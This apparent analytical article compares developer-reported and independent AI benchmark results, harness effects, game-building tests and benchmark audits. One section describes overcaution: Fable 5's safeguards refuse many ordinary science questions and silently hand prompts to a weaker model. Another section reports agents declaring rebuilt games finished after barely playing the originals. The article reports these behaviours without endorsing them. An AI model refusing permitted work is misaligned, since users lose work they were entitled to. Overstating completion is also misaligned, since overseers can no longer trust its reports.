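Games measure skills separate from those the index measures if their rankings of models differ from the index's in the same way when the tests are repeated. Few game results have met this standard so far, mostly because nobody has rerun them with another harness.

### Which view to use

Both views can be partly right, and which one to rely on depends on the decision being made. For a task that nobody has tested, the index is the best first guess, and a difference of ten points on Epoch's scale would outweigh most surprising results from a single game. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its one-number model as the simplest framework possible, which makes it a good starting point but doesn't show that nothing else matters. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model can get a low index value despite being very capable in its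 own field. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that companies releasing open-weight models may do this more aggressively. When a model does worse in a new game than its index value predicts, the index value may be too high.

If two models score within about three index points of each other, the index is a weak guide to which will do a particular job better. Results on tasks similar to that job should then count for more, provided both models used the same harness and had enough runs.

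A correct ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. In Hong's November tests, the top two models on Epoch's index both fell short of the employee standard.

An experiment can test the disagreement about general ability. Researchers would have ten models released in the same quarter play several unfamiliar games in two different harnesses, then compare each model's scores with those the index predicts. If one general ability explains the results, a model that beats its predicted score in one harness will do so in the other only about half the time. If the games measure separate skills, the same models will beat their predicted scores at the same games in both harnesses.

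## Comparing developers' results with outside results

When a developer and an outsider publish different scores for the same model, they have usually run the test differently. Exaggeration seems to be less common, at least on question sets. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of its scores were close to those the developers had reported. However, The Decoder reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration, and that the effect is larger on complex agent tests.

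GPQA is also easy for outsiders to rerun, so they would probably catch a developer who inflated a score. A video of a finished game is much harder for them to check.

### Who runs the tests

| | Developers | Independent organisations | Community testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including unreleased models and models without safeguards | Usually the public model, sometimes before launch | The public model |
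| Budget | Rarely the main limit | Limited: ARC Prize caps a run at $10,000 | Often the tester's own money, from a few dollars up |
| Number of runs | Often unstated | From one per setting to thousands of games | Often one |
| Disclosure | Scores and footnotes, seldom logs | Usually the method, often the code, but not private questions | Anything from a screenshot to a complete log |
| Incentive | To sell the model | To be trusted, and to keep developers' cooperation | Curiosity or an audience |

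These are tendencies, and some evaluators don't fit into one column. Google DeepMind, for example, helped build Game Arena, which ranks DeepMind's own models. Independent organisations can also depend on developers for early access to models, as Artificial Analysis did when it tested Claude Fable 5 before launch.

Outside testers are most useful when they disclose enough for others to repeat the test. Epoch AI publishes task definitions for several of its benchmarks and states that it uses each model's default temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and an empty system prompt. Community testers can be just as open. Readers can check far more in Hu's full log of the opening of *FireRed* than in Anthropic's 52-second video.

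In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that raising a benchmark score is expensive but well understood, while designing a benchmark worth scoring well on is much harder.

The next table compares developers' results with outside results for the same model. The developer figures come from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, which also lists rivals' scores. The one exception is the *FireRed* result, which Anthropic reported. Most of the outside figures for Fable 5 come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

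| Model and test | Developer's figure | Outside figure | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% (ARC Prize, Standard harness) | Whether the harness keeps the model's reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 92.6% | 93.2% or 55.6% (Vals AI) | How the tester counts refusals |
| Claude Fable 5, Humanity's Last Exam | 63.8%, with tools | 53% (Artificial Analysis) | Probably the tools |
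| Claude Fable 5, *Agents' Last Exam* | 48.7% | 22.0% (the benchmark's own team) | Probably mean score against pass rate |
| Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis index | 62.1, on version 4.1.1 | 64.9, at launch | Probably the version of the index |
| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | Finished the game | One badge in 2,000 turns (Hu) | The outside run stopped early |

In the first row, ARC Prize also confirmed OpenAI's 99.9% in its other harness.

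### GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released Astra two days later at the same price per token. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that neither company had the other's new model when it ran its tests, so Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI compared Astra mostly with its predecessor.

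OpenAI's launch table gives figures for Fable 5.1 in 17 of its 40 rows. Astra leads in 15 of those. Fable 5.1 leads in the other two, Humanity's Last Exam with tools (65.0% to 57.2%) and the Artificial Analysis index (65.7 to 61.2), so OpenAI published some results in which its own model scored lower.

The footnotes show how uneven some of the other comparisons are:

- Each score is the highest at any reasoning effort. If a model has six effort settings that are really equally good, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best adds about 2.5 points on average.
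- On FrontierCode, a coding test, Astra received an extra instruction to write clean code that a project could accept. It beat Fable 5.1 by 0.9 points on one version and 2.4 on the other. OpenAI says the instruction resembles one in its Codex product and that it didn't tune it for the test.
- On BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, the Claude scores come from a version with three modifications.
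- On ARC-AGI-3, only Astra's figure comes from the harness that keeps its reasoning, and there is no figure for Fable 5.1.

The two companies' own announcements are also hard to compare. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, eWeek lists 77.9% for Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for Astra. But OpenAI used a subset that works offline, and it says in a footnote that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. eWeek still picks Astra as the better model for computer use, but these two scores can't support that choice.

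eWeek probably mixed up two versions of Fable when it called Astra and Fable 5.1 nearly level on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, at 67.0 and 67.2. OpenAI's table lists 67.2 as the score for the older Fable 5 and leaves the cell for Fable 5.1 empty. The same eWeek article also gives Fable 5.1 a score of 70 in Claude Code.

Results also differ between independent scoreboards. Fable 5.1 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's general index, while Astra scored higher on Epoch AI's, where its lead grew from two points in September to three in October. The two models tied on Hong and colleagues' office tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from how much maths and software engineering each test contains. A buyer can choose between the models based on their strengths in those fields, but which one is better overall depends on whose weights one accepts.

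Testers also got opposite results on which model cost less. According to eWeek, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort and Astra $1.67, because Astra used fewer tokens. MindStudio, another tester, spent $198 on Astra and $113 on Fable 5.1 for the same set of twelve coding jobs. Each result could be correct for the tasks that tester used.

### When safeguards interrupt the test

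Fable 5, released in June, caused a problem that testers could not fully solve by changing the harness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's classifiers checked each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead, and the switch appeared only in a separate log entry. Through the API, which most testers use, flagged prompts were refused unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

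Testers dealt with this in different ways:

- Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which made up about 8% of its index tasks, so its score of 64.9 belongs partly to Opus 4.8.
- Vals AI, a testing firm, published two scores. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If Fable 5 was about 93% accurate on the questions it answered, it must have refused around 40% of them. On the firm's overall index, the choice moved the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.
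- The team behind *Agents' Last Exam* separated the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.
- ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have kept the private puzzles for 30 days.

(The three pass rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, although the same article says Fable 5 refused about 35%. The team may have counted refusals in some other way.)

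On one reading, such scores understate the model. The 55.56% score mostly reflects how many questions the classifiers blocked, so it is almost no help in judging how much science Fable 5 knows or how dangerous it would be without its safeguards.

The other reading is that the low score correctly describes what users get. On this view, testing a version without safeguards is the misleading choice, because the public can't use that version.

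Each reading is right about a different claim, so a tester should publish both scores and the share of tasks refused or diverted. Dropping the refused tasks is fair only if the tester also drops them from every other model's score, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than average. The tester should also date the scores, because Anthropic can change its classifiers without changing the model's name.

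The problem continued with Fable 5.1. eWeek reports that on one security test in Anthropic's documentation, a fallback model supplied about 23% of Fable 5.1's responses and around half of its coding responses. OpenAI handled refusals in three ways in its launch table. It left the Fable models out of three science tests because they refuse most of the questions, used Opus 5's answers where Fable 5.1 refused on a health test, and used Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards, for two other tests.

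### Asking the model to build a game

Many people's first look at a new model is now a game it has made. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr's *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 with games that several models had built from the same prompt, and said its own model scored highest for visuals and completeness. OpenAI showed a playable history of London made with Astra. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, community testers had Kimi, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek build shooters, farms, racing games and mazes.

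Having models build games is a popular test for good reasons. A game's faults become visible as soon as the player moves, shoots or walks into a wall, whereas a screenshot of a web page may not reveal that a button doesn't work. In a simple shooter, the camera, controls, collisions, enemies and score all have to work together, and anyone can see if bullets pass through enemies.

In *Vibecode Benchmarks*, Rašić makes these demonstrations easier to compare by giving models the same few games to build: a small strategy game, *Minesweeper*, a *Minecraft*-like world and a flight simulator. Visitors can play each version and read its code. The games built by Astra and Fable 5.1 appeared on September 5, within days of the models' launches. There are no scores, so visitors have to judge the games themselves.

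The collection can answer some narrow questions. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each built three of the games in Claude Code at the same effort setting. Opus 5 took three hours and cost $64 in total, while Opus 5.5 took 2 hours 21 minutes and cost $39. This is decent evidence that the newer model was cheaper for this kind of job, but it doesn't show which model made better games.

It also shows what a demonstration can leave out. Each entry is a single build, so a visitor can't tell whether a second attempt would have been much better or worse. Some models worked in full coding harnesses and others in a chatbot. Costs are missing for many entries, including Astra's and Fable 5.1's. Rašić does disclose repairs, such as fixing syntax errors by hand for one small model, which a developer would be unlikely to mention in a launch video.

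Launch-day clips are a biased sample too. Hundreds of people may try a new model, and the most impressive game spreads most widely. One widely shared imitation of *Call of Duty* had about 55,000 lines of code, but ifanr notes that Opus 5 coordinated several agents to write it. Browser games also suit models well because the web is full of code and tutorials for them.

Voting addresses part of the selection problem. On MC-Bench, a community website, visitors compare two models' *Minecraft* builds of the same prompt and choose the better one before learning which model made which. With enough votes, one lucky build matters less, and voters can't favour a company by name. But they judge mainly by appearance, so a model can win with an attractive castle even if it couldn't build a working drawbridge.

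### Two games that looked worse on closer inspection

A researcher at METR (2026) expected Claude Opus 4.6 to fail at programming text-only versions of *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, a card game based on poker, and had it try. The specifications were much simpler than the real games and included only one character or one starting deck. The model worked in a plain loop with internet access, at maximum effort. The runs cost about $20 and $6.

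The researcher played each version for around two hours in March 2026 and could play mostly as in the real game. Making something of that quality would have taken the researcher an estimated two to eight weeks. The versions had many faults. In *Slay the Spire*, the map didn't clearly show which places were connected, many events were missing, and the boss Time Eater lacked its special ability. In *Balatro*, some card descriptions couldn't be read in full.

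In July the researcher examined *Slay the Spire* again and found further problems of moderate severity, which only an experienced player, or someone who played for a long time or looked closely, would notice. The researcher's general impression is that models' products often look good at first but worse on longer inspection, whereas a first look at a person's work is a better guide to its quality.

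The note is more informative than most demonstrations because it includes unflattering details. The *Balatro* version was a second attempt, made from the researcher's clearer specification after the first had a clumsy interface. The researcher used cheats to reach the final boss of *Slay the Spire* faster, and wrote no strict scoring rubric. When Opus 4.6 tried to build both games with all their features, one had obvious flaws and the other was unplayable. The results are still only one person's judgement of two games built by an old model.

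### Scoring a built game by its parts

Structured benchmarks try to replace that kind of judgement with a repeatable one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GameCraft-Bench*, gave agents written descriptions of 140 games to build in Godot, a free program for making games. Each agent also submitted recorded key presses and mouse clicks that showed its game off. The test replayed them, and a language model scored the footage against a hidden rubric:

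score = build × (0.15 M + 0.35 D + 0.15 V + 0.35 A)

M is core mechanics, D is depth of content, V is how clearly the game shows what is happening, and A is art and presentation. "Build" is 0 if the game won't start or no recording is readable, and 1 otherwise.

Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 41.5%. It scored 55.3% for mechanics, 39.5% for depth, 42.8% for clarity and 36.9% for art. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 2.2%, but it often failed to submit usable recordings, so that figure isn't a fair measure of its games. People who scored a small sample of another model's games gave them an average of 22.7%, compared with the automated judge's 26.0%.

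Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *GameRecreationBench*, set a harder task in November. The agent gets no description. It has to play one of 100 existing games through screenshots, keyboard and mouse, then rebuild it. The researchers run the same scenarios in the copy and the original, and a model compares the two videos. These are the leading systems:

| Model and harness | Total | Mechanics | Visuals | Game flow | Interaction | Stability | Cost per game |
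|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 55.1 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 58.9 | 64.7 | $30.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 52.7 | 59.2 | 44.6 | 47.5 | 59.1 | 62.5 | $40.92 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Antigravity | 51.8 | 57.1 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 59.1 | 60.9 | $17.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 46.2 | 50.1 | 43.5 | 37.0 | 56.2 | 51.2 | $5.80 |

Game flow covers how play starts, ends, restarts and moves between levels. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 comes almost entirely from visuals, where Anthropic ranked Opus 5.5 first at launch. The tasks were different, so this result doesn't refute Anthropic's ranking, but it is a good reason for a second test.

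The benchmark results also support the METR researcher's impression. Astra earned 69.9% of the points available in a game's opening scenario and 45.7% of those beyond it. Most of the lost points were for things the agents left out entirely, because they had hardly played the original games. The median length of their longest single playthrough ranged from 21 to 144 seconds across systems, yet in 691 of 700 runs the agent itself declared the job finished. A short demonstration clip is likely to show the best part of such a game.

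The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-6.1 Sol's total rose from 46.2 in Codex to 51.5 in Claude Code, mainly because it played further into the originals. It trails Opus 5.5 by 6.4 points when run in Codex, its own company's harness, and by 1.1 points when run in Claude Code. The paper does not include a run of Opus 5.5 in Codex.

GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge and scored its own work, so Lu and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rescore 70 of the copies. Gemini's scores were 6.4 points higher on average but put the seven systems in the same order, so the order is more trustworthy than any system's exact score.

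### Checking the tests themselves

Two evaluators can agree on a score and both be wrong if the test is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scores 81.2% on this benchmark. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so either Fable 5.1 passes some of the broken tasks or the estimate is too high. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and has published no comparable score for Astra, but its audit came out in July, before Fable 5.1 existed, so it was not a response to that model's score.

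Old question sets have errors too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study that ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The 63 wrong keys are only 1.2% of the questions. Errors at that rate hardly matter for a model scoring 60%, but they could reverse the order of two models scoring above 95%.

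Epoch AI has begun to do this kind of checking systematically. In early October 2026, it announced its Benchmark Reviews, which are meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. On October 23, it reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four other benchmarks lacked enough information for a verdict.

Three flawed benchmarks out of four is a poor result, but Epoch may have started with popular or suspicious ones, so the same share may not apply to all benchmarks. Readers need to read the review itself to learn whether a "Flawed" benchmark's scores are too high, too low or in the wrong order. Epoch also publishes its own benchmarks, which somebody else needs to check. It paid for an outside audit of one of them, its *Earthborne Rangers* test.

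Designers can do some of the checking before release. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol play each original game by the scoring instructions, and it earned full points on every criterion. So if a copy loses points, it isn't because the instructions were impossible to follow.

### Reconciling two results

Faced with two conflicting scores, a reader can work through the differences in this order:

1. Match the model version, including its safeguards and any fallback model.
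2. Match the version of the test and the set of tasks.
3. Match the reasoning effort, and check whether either score is the best of several settings.
4. Match the harness, with its tools, memory and time limits.
5. Match the attempts. One tester may report the best run and the other an average, or leave out restarts.
6. Match the scoring, including partial credit and refusals.
7. Compare the remaining gap with chance. If two testers each run 100 tasks and get 40% and 46%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a gap of 6 needs no further explanation.

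If the developer's result and the outside result still differ, the best next step is to rerun one of the tests with a single setting changed. There is good reason to suspect that one of the results is wrong only when the settings match and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Fable 5 scores 48.7% on *Agents' Last Exam* in OpenAI's table and 22.0% in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The 22.0% includes tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it treated those. The 22.0% is a pass rate, while the 48.7% is probably a mean score, like OpenAI's figure for Astra in the same row. Astra's mean score is 25 points above its pass rate, and Fable 5's two figures are 27 points apart, so the difference in scoring could account for nearly the whole gap. Fable 5's 22.0% is therefore the figure comparable to GPT-5.5's pass rate of 24.0%.
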